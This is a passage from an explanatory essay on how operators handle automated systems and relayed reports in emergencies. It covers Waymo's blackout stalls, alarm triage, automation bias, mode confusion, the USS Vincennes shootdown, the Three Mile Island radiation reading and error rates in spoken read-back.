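The delays also affected Waymo's telephone line for police, fire crews and other first responders. Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's Department of Emergency Management told a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that her dispatchers had made 31 calls to the line and spent long periods on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two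 fires, one at the substation where the blackout began.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had slowed its answers on the hotline too. It is unclear whether the same staff handled both. People who could see a car blocking an ambulance also had to wait, although their reports were the most urgent Waymo was receiving. Mayor Daniel Lurie avoided the wait by calling Waymo's chief executive and asking him to get the cars off the road, which few people in an emergency can do.

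### What the numbers show

The SFCTA account also says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That cannot be right if Waymo's figures are correct, since only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Someone probably reported the number of stops as the number of cars, a change similar to the one made to the Tank 4 reading.

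Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. The company had to send people to retrieve the remaining cars, which is consistent with the 63 or more manual retrievals that SFCTA reports.

The number of stops is a rough measure of the harm. It includes cars that waited in ordinary traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. It also counts a two-minute pause and a 40-minute obstruction equally, so it can hide the worst delays. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, refused to give even the number of stalled vehicles at a conference with the regulator on 9 January. Waymo released the count three weeks later.

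At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, and when it would have more capacity. Without the staffing figures and the rate of requests, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo was slightly short of staff or needed several times as many workers, because under the queue formula either could produce long delays.

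Early on, experts quoted by Axios suspected instead that the blackout had cut the mobile phone service between the cars and the remote staff. To someone on the street, a car that has lost its connection looks the same as a car waiting in a long queue. Waymo's explanation fits the delays on the hotline better, but it rests largely on the company's word.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports him, since it says the cars asked for help and waited as designed. Asking for help is a sensible precaution for a single car, but the company needs a fleet-wide plan for when hundreds ask at once. Waymo took almost an hour from the surge to suspend the service.

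The cars may also have made their own queue longer. Waymo attributes some of the stops to congestion, and cars waiting for answers had added to it. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a request from the car at the back then doesn't help until someone clears the car in front, even if the request from the back was sent first.

### Sorting reports by urgency

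Control rooms and robotaxi companies can both sort reports so that people handle the urgent ones first. For alarms, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests making about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. This works because the high-priority share is small. Suppose 90 requests an hour reach the worker who can handle 60, but only 5% are urgent and the worker drops everything else to take them. The formula then gives a mean time of about 65 seconds for an urgent request, even though the total backlog keeps growing. If people mark 80% of the requests as urgent, 72 urgent ones arrive every hour and the urgent queue also grows without limit.

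Sorting doesn't help the lowest-ranked requests, which may never get an answer during a long surge. It also requires someone to judge correctly, often years in advance, what will matter. At Three Mile Island, the alarm for high water in the sump was a strong clue that coolant was escaping, but an engineer ranking alarms one by one might have put it well below the alarms for the reactor itself.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had set up a form of triage for operational problems. To sort requests well, its staff need to know what is happening around each car, because a car in an empty street and a car in front of an ambulance may both send a query about whether they can cross a junction. The triage therefore has to draw on the cars' sensors or on calls from first responders. KTVU quotes a company official as saying that a line of communication would always be open during large events.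 Keeping separate staff for that line would protect it from a surge in the cars' requests, but those staff would be idle on most days.

### Hiding alarms

Another approach is to reduce the number of reports. Control rooms usually do this through *suppression*, which stops an alarm from reaching the operator while its cause is still present. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. Engineers can also program the system to hide certain alarms in certain conditions, such as low-flow alarms after a pump stops. For an alarm that keeps switching on and off, they can add a short delay or require the measurement to move clearly back inside its limit before the alarm resets.

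Suppression can hide a genuine warning, as it did on Air France 447, when a rule silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was deep in a stall. Low flow after a pump stops is also ambiguous, because the pipe may have burst at the same time. A time limit on shelving protects against forgetting to turn an alarm back on, the same kind of error that left MISO's program switched off in 2003. A visible list would let operators check which alarms are hidden, although they may have little time to read it during a flood.

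Engineers often start by fixing what the IChemE Safety Centre calls "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and needlessly. Fixing a few of them can remove much of the daily alarm load with little effort. This may help less in a flood, when hundreds of different alarms can each sound once. If the simpler fix fails, the guidance recommends reviewing every alarm.

### Letting the machine decide

Waymo has chosen to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars there use that information to handle dark signals with fewer confirmations. If this halved the requests in the queue example from 90 an hour to 45, the backlog would stop growing and requests would take an average of four minutes to resolve. The company would have to raise its capacity from 60 requests an hour to 105 to get the same average by adding staff alone.

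The risk is that a car will cross when a person would have told it to wait. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but they probably include some that remote staff approved, so they do not show how well the cars do without help. Police officers were also directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where the rule for a four-way stop does not apply. Because the cars run similar software, a bad decision at one junction could recur across the fleet. Remote staff would also lose information, since they learn something about street conditions from every request.

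Waymo has also introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This could help managers step in sooner without making the cars less cautious. If the alert threshold is too low, though, the company may pull taxis off the road and strand passengers unnecessarily.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman has also proposed mock disaster drills with city officials. A drill in which many cars send help requests at once while dispatchers call the hotline would measure how many requests the staff can handle in an hour.

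## How operators misread automated systems

Enough staff and a well-sorted queue give somebody time to look at a report, but that person can still get it wrong when the display is correct. On 3 July 1988, the computers aboard the American warship USS Vincennes showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards them, and he shot it down. The crew were in the middle of a battle, but much calmer people in experiments have also overlooked or disregarded accurate instruments.

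### Out of the loop

An operator who hands a task over to automation has less reason to follow it closely, but may have to take it back without warning. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this by giving people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, to help with it. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. Poor awareness of the situation went with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, since people watching a program choose a route don't have to compare the alternatives as they would if they were choosing it themselves.

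The operator at Tank 4 could say that the pressure was rising because they remembered the earlier reading. If an automatic controller had been running the cooling and had handed the tank over at 14:00 to someone who had been busy elsewhere, that person could have reported only "8.2 bar".

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that with more automation, people did better while everything worked but worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over. It measured this trade-off with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to +1 (always better). The average was +0.51 for normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. The trade-off was steeper in experiments that compared automation that only gathers and interprets information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. Those averages were +0.68 and −0.90, though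 the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments. A rank correlation measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so these figures cannot predict how much worse a given operator will do.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, and would rather draw design principles from observation. Their doubt is reasonable, since most of the 18 experiments used students as participants and a real plant seldom fails as cleanly as a simulator. Findings on partly automated cars are also inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not. The laboratory results are a good reason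 to expect trouble when automation hands back control, but a poor basis for choosing an exact level of automation.

### Automation bias

People can also make errors while the automation is still running, by relying on an automated aid instead of the instruments. This automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

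*Automation*, a report Linda Skitka wrote for NASA, describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

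| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka gives the totals and the numbers of errors, and the other figures are calculated from those by subtraction. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, against 3% for students without it. They followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because the aid was right so often. If the success rates in the table stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good only if it were wrong on more than about one event in five.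 That calculation treats every event as equally important, but in an emergency, the events an aid handles badly may be the ones that matter most, because its designers did not foresee them.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The errors were more common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

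*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the problem as over-reliance on AI systems. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can lead organizations to prescribe more training when the error has other causes. The timings in Skitka's experiment support this objection for omission errors. Without the aid, something needed a response every 40 seconds on average, whereas with it an unannounced event occurred only once every 11 minutes, and a gauge that nobody responded to returned to normal after 10 seconds. To be sure of catching the event, a student would have had to check the gauges every few seconds for 11 minutes while steering, so it is hard to call someone careless for looking less often. Commission errors are harder to excuse, because the aid had just indicated where to look and one glance would have revealed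 the mistake.

Experts make these errors too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that both novices and experts become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

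When operators pass on a report, they may add evidence that never existed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and then asked how they had reached their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" seeing signs they would have expected but that were not there. An operator who tells a supervisor that they checked a gauge may therefore sincerely believe it even if they did not.

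### A second person and a reminder to check

The obvious remedies are to add another person and to tell people to check. Skitka tried both with 144 students. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. Some crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some crews learned that they could check the aid, some learned that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

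On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Pairs did not do detectably better than students working alone, although two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. This was partly because the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. But real second operators have other work too, and two people watching the same aid have the same reason to stop looking at the gauges.

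The "Verify" prompt made no detectable difference either. Crews who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for crews told that they must check and 3.8 for crews given ordinary training. Even the best training left crews following over 40% of the wrong instructions, and it did not reduce omission errors. An organization that relies on a second person to check would do better to give that person a different source of information, such as a gauge that the aid does not read.

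### Mode confusion

Many machines run different programs, or modes, at different times, and the same number can mean different things in each. Mode confusion is being wrong about which mode is in control. Suppose an autopilot has a single dial for descent. In one mode, "33" means an angle of 3.3 degrees, and in another it means 3,300 feet a minute. At 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees loses about 850 feet a minute, so a pilot who wants that angle but has the autopilot in the other mode will descend almost four times as fast as intended. If an air traffic controller asks, the pilot will look at the "33" and report that the approach is normal.

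In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested airline pilots in a simulator and traced most of the pilots' difficulties to not knowing which mode was active and not fully understanding how the automation worked. NASA psychologist Stephen Casner was still warning about "pilots who don't understand what the machine is doing" in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014).

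Automation can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. The operator did nothing to cause the change, so has no reason to look for one. NASA advised the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that displays on future flight decks must highlight changes and that pilots need an accurate idea of how their systems work. A small label naming the current mode is not enough, because the pilot has to notice when it changes. Training can teach pilots what each mode does, but they still need the display to know which one is running.

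### The USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a computer system that combines data from radar and other sensors to track many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The ship's radar detected the airliner at about 06:47 GMT, 47 nautical miles away. Just over seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing about 290 people.

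The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the official inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes:

| | What the crew told Rogers | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An Iranian F-14 fighter | An aircraft sending the code that air traffic control had given flight 655 |
| Route | It had left the usual route and was moving to attack | It was within the 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre |
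| Altitude | Descending rapidly | Climbing all the way from take-off |

The wrong identification came from a real signal. Ships can send a radio query to an aircraft, and a device on board replies with a code. Early in the flight, one of the ship's crew picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it stayed aimed there as the airliner flew away because the equipment did not track aircraft automatically. The inquiry thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far. This resembles mode confusion, since the console correctly displayed a code received from one place and the operator attributed it to an aircraft that was no longer there. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but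 nobody else in the room challenged the label.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who helped track aircraft, began reporting that it was descending, although the read-out at his station would have shown it climbing. By one account in the inquiry, he put the descent at 1,000 feet per mile. He feared that the gunboat battle was distracting the others, so he repeated the report whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting.

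The captain's air-defence adviser passed the descent on as a fact without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. Like Skitka's students, who trusted a machine over accurate gauges, he accepted a colleague's confident summary instead of making a check that would have taken a few seconds.

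It is uncertain whether the false reports of a descent led Rogers to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the adviser's last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made no difference, because the aircraft was close, on course for the ship and not answering warnings. Crist's view is somewhat more persuasive. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers already believed it was an F-14 and had permission to fire, but he held off. The main changes after that were the shorter distance and the reports of a descent.

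Crist found that the ship's report to its superiors contradicted its tapes. The error also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

### Stress, expectation and the missing arrow

The inquiry brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that does not fit and perceive what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the gunboats were already threatening the ship. Humr and colleagues similarly describe how confirmation bias,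 the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs, can sustain a mistaken picture of a situation.

This is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and already knew the outcome of the error they were explaining. Almost any mistake made under pressure can be attributed to expectation afterwards. Three other crew members supported the claim of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. One man shouting on a shared circuit could easily have convinced the others.

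Critics of the ship's design give more weight to its displays. The large screens that the captain and his advisers used could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared only as a number on smaller read-outs, so anyone checking whether the aircraft was climbing had to look twice and remember the first figure. The airliner gained an average of about 1,650 feet a minute, or 275 feet in ten seconds, which is a small change in a five-digit number for someone also following a gun battle. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so this criticism comes partly from the inquiry itself.

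Some critics also blame the track number, the label that the crew used to call up an aircraft's data. They argue that Aegis changed the airliner's number and reassigned the old one to another aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would then have read the other aircraft's altitude, which would explain how a trained operator could report a steady descent without imagining it. But according to the inquiry's summary, the airliner was track 4131 within seconds of its detection, so somebody would have had to keep using an older number for several minutes. The tapes are a better test of the theory than anyone's memory because they recorded which buttons the operators pressed.

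Stress and poor displays can both be part of the explanation. A tense crew member is more likely to misremember a number, and an arrow on the display would have left less to remember. But the two causes call for different fixes, and if the Navy had blamed only stress, it might have selected calmer officers and left the displays unchanged.

The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* states that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. If so, a crew could read the situation correctly with the information available at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was about 18 miles away and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

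The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Commander Lustig and reports that he was faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crowe opposed punishing anyone, arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. But he wanted a senior officer to confirm the important reports, especially any that changed how the situation looked just before firing. Limiting checks to those reports is sensible. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, which was enough time for the adviser to look at his own console.

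### Displays that explain themselves

An arrow beside the altitude is a simple example of a *transparency display*, one that helps an operator understand what an automated system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. These roughly match Endsley's three levels of awareness. For Tank 4, such a display might read:

- **What:** Inlet valve closed by the automatic controller at 13:52.
- **Why:** Cooling has failed and pressure is 8.2 bar, up from 6 at 13:30.
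- **Next:** Relief valve will open at about 14:20 unless cooling returns.

An operator who had been out of the loop could read this message over the phone almost word for word, and the director would learn about the danger in time. The National Academies distinguish transparency, which helps people follow a system in real time, from explainability, which tells them afterwards how it reached a result. In an emergency, that explanation comes too late to change the decision.

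Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested this approach with people directing a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the plan alone, the middle level added the agent's reasoning, and the highest also added its projections and uncertainty. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information that the participants had, such as the commander's intentions. With more transparency, participants chose the right plan more often and trusted the agent more, without taking longer to decide or having a higher workload.

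The result makes sense, because a participant who can see which facts the agent used can also see which one it lacks. But an agent that is wrong three times in eight gives people constant practice at catching its errors. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and a good industrial system might be wrong far less often. People may stop reading the system's reasons long before they encounter a bad one. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), also found promising effects on awareness and performance without extra workload. Studies in simulators cannot show whether those gains last through months of routine shifts.

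Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. People were more likely to accept the system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The tasks were not emergencies, but time pressure is unlikely to make people more critical of a fluent explanation. The most useful reasons for an operator are therefore ones they can check against another source. For example, an operator can check "cooling has failed" against the flow gauge, but "high confidence of overpressure" doesn't tell them what to check.

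Forecasts need similar care. The software's estimate that the valve on Tank 4 will open at 14:20 assumes that the pressure keeps rising at the same rate. If the reaction speeds up, the valve will open sooner. If an operator passes on "14:20" without that assumption, a crew may treat it as a deadline and plan to use every minute before it. The display could give a range, such as 14:12 to 14:20, but people relaying it may still report only one end.

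A better altitude display would not have corrected every error on the Vincennes. An arrow showing the direction of altitude change would have contradicted the shouted reports of a descent, but the aircraft would still have carried the label "F-14". To question that label, the crew needed to see that it came from a single reply, several minutes old, to a query aimed at the airfield.

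## Passing a reading on by voice

When someone passes on a reading by phone, the listener may hear the number correctly but not learn where or when it was taken, as happened with the "F-14" label on the Vincennes.

A number such as 1,200 means little unless the listener also knows the unit, where and when the reading was taken, and the method, including whether the figure was measured or calculated. A printed form has boxes for these details, but in speech the listener has to remember them while the speaker keeps talking. The person who took the reading may not think to mention where they were standing, because it is obvious to them.

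### The 1,200-millirem reading

On Friday 30 March 1979, two days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the plant's staff deliberately released some radioactive gas. Pressure in the make-up tank, which feeds water back to the reactor's cooling system, had risen until water could no longer flow in. James Floyd, the Unit 2 operations supervisor, decided to relieve the pressure by moving gas into a storage tank called a waste gas decay tank. He knew the system leaked and some gas would escape, but he considered the transfer necessary and ordered it to start at 7:10 a.m. without checking with other managers. At 7:44 he asked for a helicopter to measure the radiation.

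The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, describes the calls that followed in its narrative, which Three Mile Island Alert reprints. The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a millirem is a unit of radiation dose.

| Time | Who told whom | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 7:56 and 8:01 | Helicopter crew to the plant | 1,000, then 1,200 millirems per hour, 130 feet (40 metres) above the Unit 2 vent stack |
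| 8:34 | Floyd to Kevin Molloy, the county's emergency director | There has been a radiation release |
| About 8:54 | The state emergency agency to Molloy | Radiation has risen, but no evacuation is needed |
| Shortly before 9:00 | A report from the plant to NRC headquarters | The waste gas decay tanks are full (this was wrong) |
| Minutes later | Someone in the room to senior NRC officials | Three Mile Island has detected 1,200 millirems per hour |
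| Soon after | Harold Collins of the NRC to Oran Henderson, head of the state agency | Evacuate people up to 10 miles downwind |
| 9:25 | Henderson to Molloy | Expect an official evacuation order in five minutes |
| Shortly after 10:00 | Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, to Governor Richard Thornburgh | No evacuation is needed |

The number had such an effect because it happened to match an estimate made moments earlier. The evening before, an NRC section leader named Lake Barrett had helped work out how much radiation would escape if the waste gas decay tanks filled up and their relief valves opened. When the false report arrived that the tanks had filled, senior officials asked him what dose that would mean for people outside the plant. He made a quick calculation and told them 1,200 millirems per hour at ground level. He recalled that within 10 or 15 seconds, somebody announced the reading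 from Three Mile Island, which was also 1,200 millirems per hour.

The officials received the value and unit unchanged, but the commission found that they went ahead without knowing whether the reading was taken on or off the site, whether it came from the ground or a helicopter, or what its source was. The location matters because gas spreads out and thins as it drifts away from a stack. *The NRC at Three Mile Island*, a blog post by Devanney, puts the ground-level dose from the actual release at least 100 times lower than Barrett's figure of 1,200 millirems per hour, which would make it 12 millirems per hour or less. Under US guidelines, officials were to consider evacuation if they expected a dose of 1,000 millirems or more. A person outdoors would reach that in 50 minutes at 1,200 millirems per hour, but would need about three and a half days at 12.

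If the reading had been passed on with its location, it would have counted against the theory that the tanks were venting. A release big enough to produce 1,200 millirems per hour on the ground outside the plant should have produced a much higher reading in a helicopter directly above the stack. The exact match between the reading and the calculated figure was also weak evidence for the theory. A quick calculation based on a hypothetical leak could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so even if the theory had been right, the two figures would have agreed exactly only by luck.

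### Who misread it

Accounts differ on who made the mistake. According to the Kemeny commission, the officials in the room did not know what the number referred to, which is slightly different from believing it was a dose off the site. The commission says that Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told Collins to recommend an evacuation, and that Collins apparently chose the distance of 10 miles himself. A second inquiry, which the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC, gives a different account of how the number reached the room and who chose the distance. Devanney, citing J. Samuel Walker's 2004 history of the accident, writes that Collins knew something about the reading that Denton did not.

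If Devanney is right, someone in the same room as the NRC's decision-maker knew at least some of the missing context and would have supplied it if asked. Devanney is a blogger retelling a historian's account, and he puts the helicopter's peak reading at 7:10, some 50 minutes earlier than the commission does. The commission's version draws on testimony from the year of the accident and is probably more reliable on the sequence of events. In both accounts, nobody in the room tried to confirm the number before recommending an evacuation.

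Devanney also gives the reading as 12 milligrays per hour. For gamma radiation, which such a meter mostly detects, that equals 1,200 millirems per hour. Someone who heard "twelve" from one caller and "twelve hundred" from another, with no units, would think the radiation had changed a hundredfold.

### The people who checked

Other people heard the same number and correctly concluded that evacuation was unnecessary. Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's Bureau of Radiation Protection, already knew about the 1,200 reading when one of Henderson's aides told him of the recommendation to evacuate. A call to an NRC official at the plant strengthened his belief that nobody needed to leave. He tried to phone the governor, but the lines were busy, so he went to the governor's office to argue against evacuation.

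Charles Gallina, an NRC official at the plant, heard about his own headquarters' recommendation from an angry plant employee, whose wife had heard about it. By then, Molloy had warned on the radio that an evacuation might follow. Gallina checked the radiation readings on and off the site, asked a reactor inspector how things stood, and phoned his superiors to try to have the recommendation withdrawn. He and Gerusky needed no special equipment, because they could ask somebody who could see the instruments. NRC headquarters could have done the same, although its contact with the plant had been poor since the accident began.

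Hendrie later apologised to the governor for his staff's error. By then the state had advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, and soon after 12:30 p.m. the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area within 5 miles of the plant. The misread number was not the only reason for this advice. Officials in the room also doubted whether the plant's staff would do the right thing, and Hendrie told the governor he would move his own family out if his wife were pregnant, because nobody knew what would happen next.

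The number also damaged trust in the company. At 11 a.m. its vice-president, John Herbein, told reporters that an aircraft had measured about 300 to 350 millirems per hour. The reporters had already heard the figure of 1,200, which Herbein had not. Two aircraft readings of the same release can differ that much and both be correct if the aircraft took them at different times or in different parts of the plume. But neither figure came with a time or place, so reporters who already suspected the company of lying had another reason to think so.

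### How often spoken messages go wrong

Such errors appear to be very common on American railway radio. In the largest study of it, *An Analysis of Freight Railroad Voice Communications*, Chase, Multer and McInnis (2024) analysed recordings made in 2005 and 2006 at three large freight railroads. Most of the conversations were between train crews and dispatchers, who control which trains and work crews may use each stretch of track. Of 4,973 usable conversations, 3,930 (79%) contained at least one error, and 95% of the errors went undetected.

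Nearly all of those errors were in phrasing. Railway rules require speakers to say numbers digit by digit ("one-five-three") and to spell out directions, and speakers broke one of these rules in 3,839 of the 3,930 conversations. The study's breakdown shows other errors in about 8% of the conversations, including omissions (132 conversations), failures to follow procedure (75) and swapped digits (22).

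A dispatcher who hears "one fifty-three" and understands it has no reason to interrupt and ask for "one-five-three", so the rule-breaking goes uncorrected. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that 95% of the wrong numbers were missed.

Chase and colleagues also summarise earlier research on railways and air traffic control, where the rates vary widely. The last row of this table comes from Barenfanger and colleagues, who in 2004 studied laboratories that telephoned test results to hospital staff.

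| Setting | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US freight railroads | Any error, including phrasing | 79% of conversations |
| US freight railroads | Any error other than phrasing | About 8% of conversations |
| British track maintenance | Failing to repeat a message back adequately | 83% of conversations |
| British track maintenance | Communication errors found in transcripts | 41 errors in 188 conversations |
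| Air traffic control | Non-standard phrasing | 48% of conversations |
| Air traffic control | Departing from the rules for repeating instructions back | Under 1% of communications |
| Telephoned laboratory results | A mistake found when the recipient repeated the result | 3.5% of 822 calls |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. The two British rows both describe 188 conversations between signallers and track workers, probably the same ones, but one rate is about four times the other. The researchers also caught errors in different ways. A laboratory that asks staff to repeat a result finds only the mistakes in the repetition, while someone replaying a tape can count every departure from the rulebook.

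Error rates also depend on the unit counted. If a speaker breaks the digit rule on one number in ten, a conversation that contains 15 numbers has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one lapse. Air traffic researchers who count single transmissions will therefore report lower rates than railway researchers who count whole conversations, even if pilots and train crews are equally careful.

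Identifying errors also takes judgement. When a second person coded some of the American recordings, the two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.475 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Speakers caught 35 of the 41 errors (85%) in the British transcripts, compared with 5% in the American study. Chase and colleagues suggest that differences in working practices or in the definition of an error may explain the gap. The definition probably explains most of it, since people correct a wrong track number far more readily than a failure to spell out "west".

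These rates are of little help in understanding a case like the 1,200-millirem reading, because a researcher listening to a tape of the NRC's room would have heard a correct number with a correct unit and marked the sentence as accurate. Chase and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted omissions, since a recording does not show what a speaker should have included. Their sample is also overwhelmingly routine, and only 80 of the conversations were about safety or emergencies. In the British research, 8% of the miscommunications happened in abnormal conditions and none during an emergency.

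### Read-back and its blind spot

The standard protection against mishearing is *read-back*, in which the listener repeats the message so the speaker can check what the listener understood. Railways and aviation both require it for instructions that affect safety. Saying the message aloud also helps the listener remember it.

In Barenfanger and colleagues' laboratory study, repeating the message back exposed errors in 29 calls that might otherwise have reached a patient's notes. But it works only if the speaker listens to the reply. In the air traffic research, controllers failed to correct half of the read-backs that departed from the rules.

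The larger weakness of read-back is that it checks what the listener heard against what the speaker said, but checks neither against the instrument. Suppose that in 1,000 messages, speakers give the wrong number in 20 and listeners mishear the right number in another 30. Without read-back, 50 listeners end up with a wrong number. If speakers notice half of the misheard numbers during read-back, 35 wrong numbers remain. If they notice all of them, 20 still remain, because those listeners correctly repeated a wrong number. Those 20 are also harder to find after read-back, because two people have confirmed them.

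A speaker who made a slip of the tongue may catch it on hearing it repeated. Chase and colleagues included a category for speakers who fail to do so, and found only six or seven conversations that fit it. Repeating the number doesn't help someone who has misread a gauge, because it is the number they expect to hear. Even if every report of a descent had been read back perfectly to the tactical information coordinator on the Vincennes, the error could have gone unnoticed.

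Read-back would not have helped at NRC headquarters either, because an official could have repeated "1,200 millirems per hour" and received a truthful "yes". The useful reply would have been an interpretation, such as "So people off the site are getting 1,200 millirems per hour at ground level?" Anyone who knew about the helicopter would have said no. Restating the meaning is the better way to check what a number refers to, although repeating the exact words is better for checking the number itself or a name. A listener with time for only a few more words should ask where and when the reading was taken.

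Repeating a message takes time on a busy channel, and Chase and colleagues warn that speakers may change the message when they say it again. About 4% of the transmissions in the American railway study were repeats, often because of poor reception. Read-back also takes longest when messages are complicated, which is when listeners need it most. In Kim Cardosi's research on air traffic control, the error rate was 3% for clearances with one to four pieces of information and almost three times as high for those with five or more. Chase and colleagues found no clear link between complexity and errors on the railways, but their count included so many phrasing lapses that these may have hidden one.

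### Structured handover

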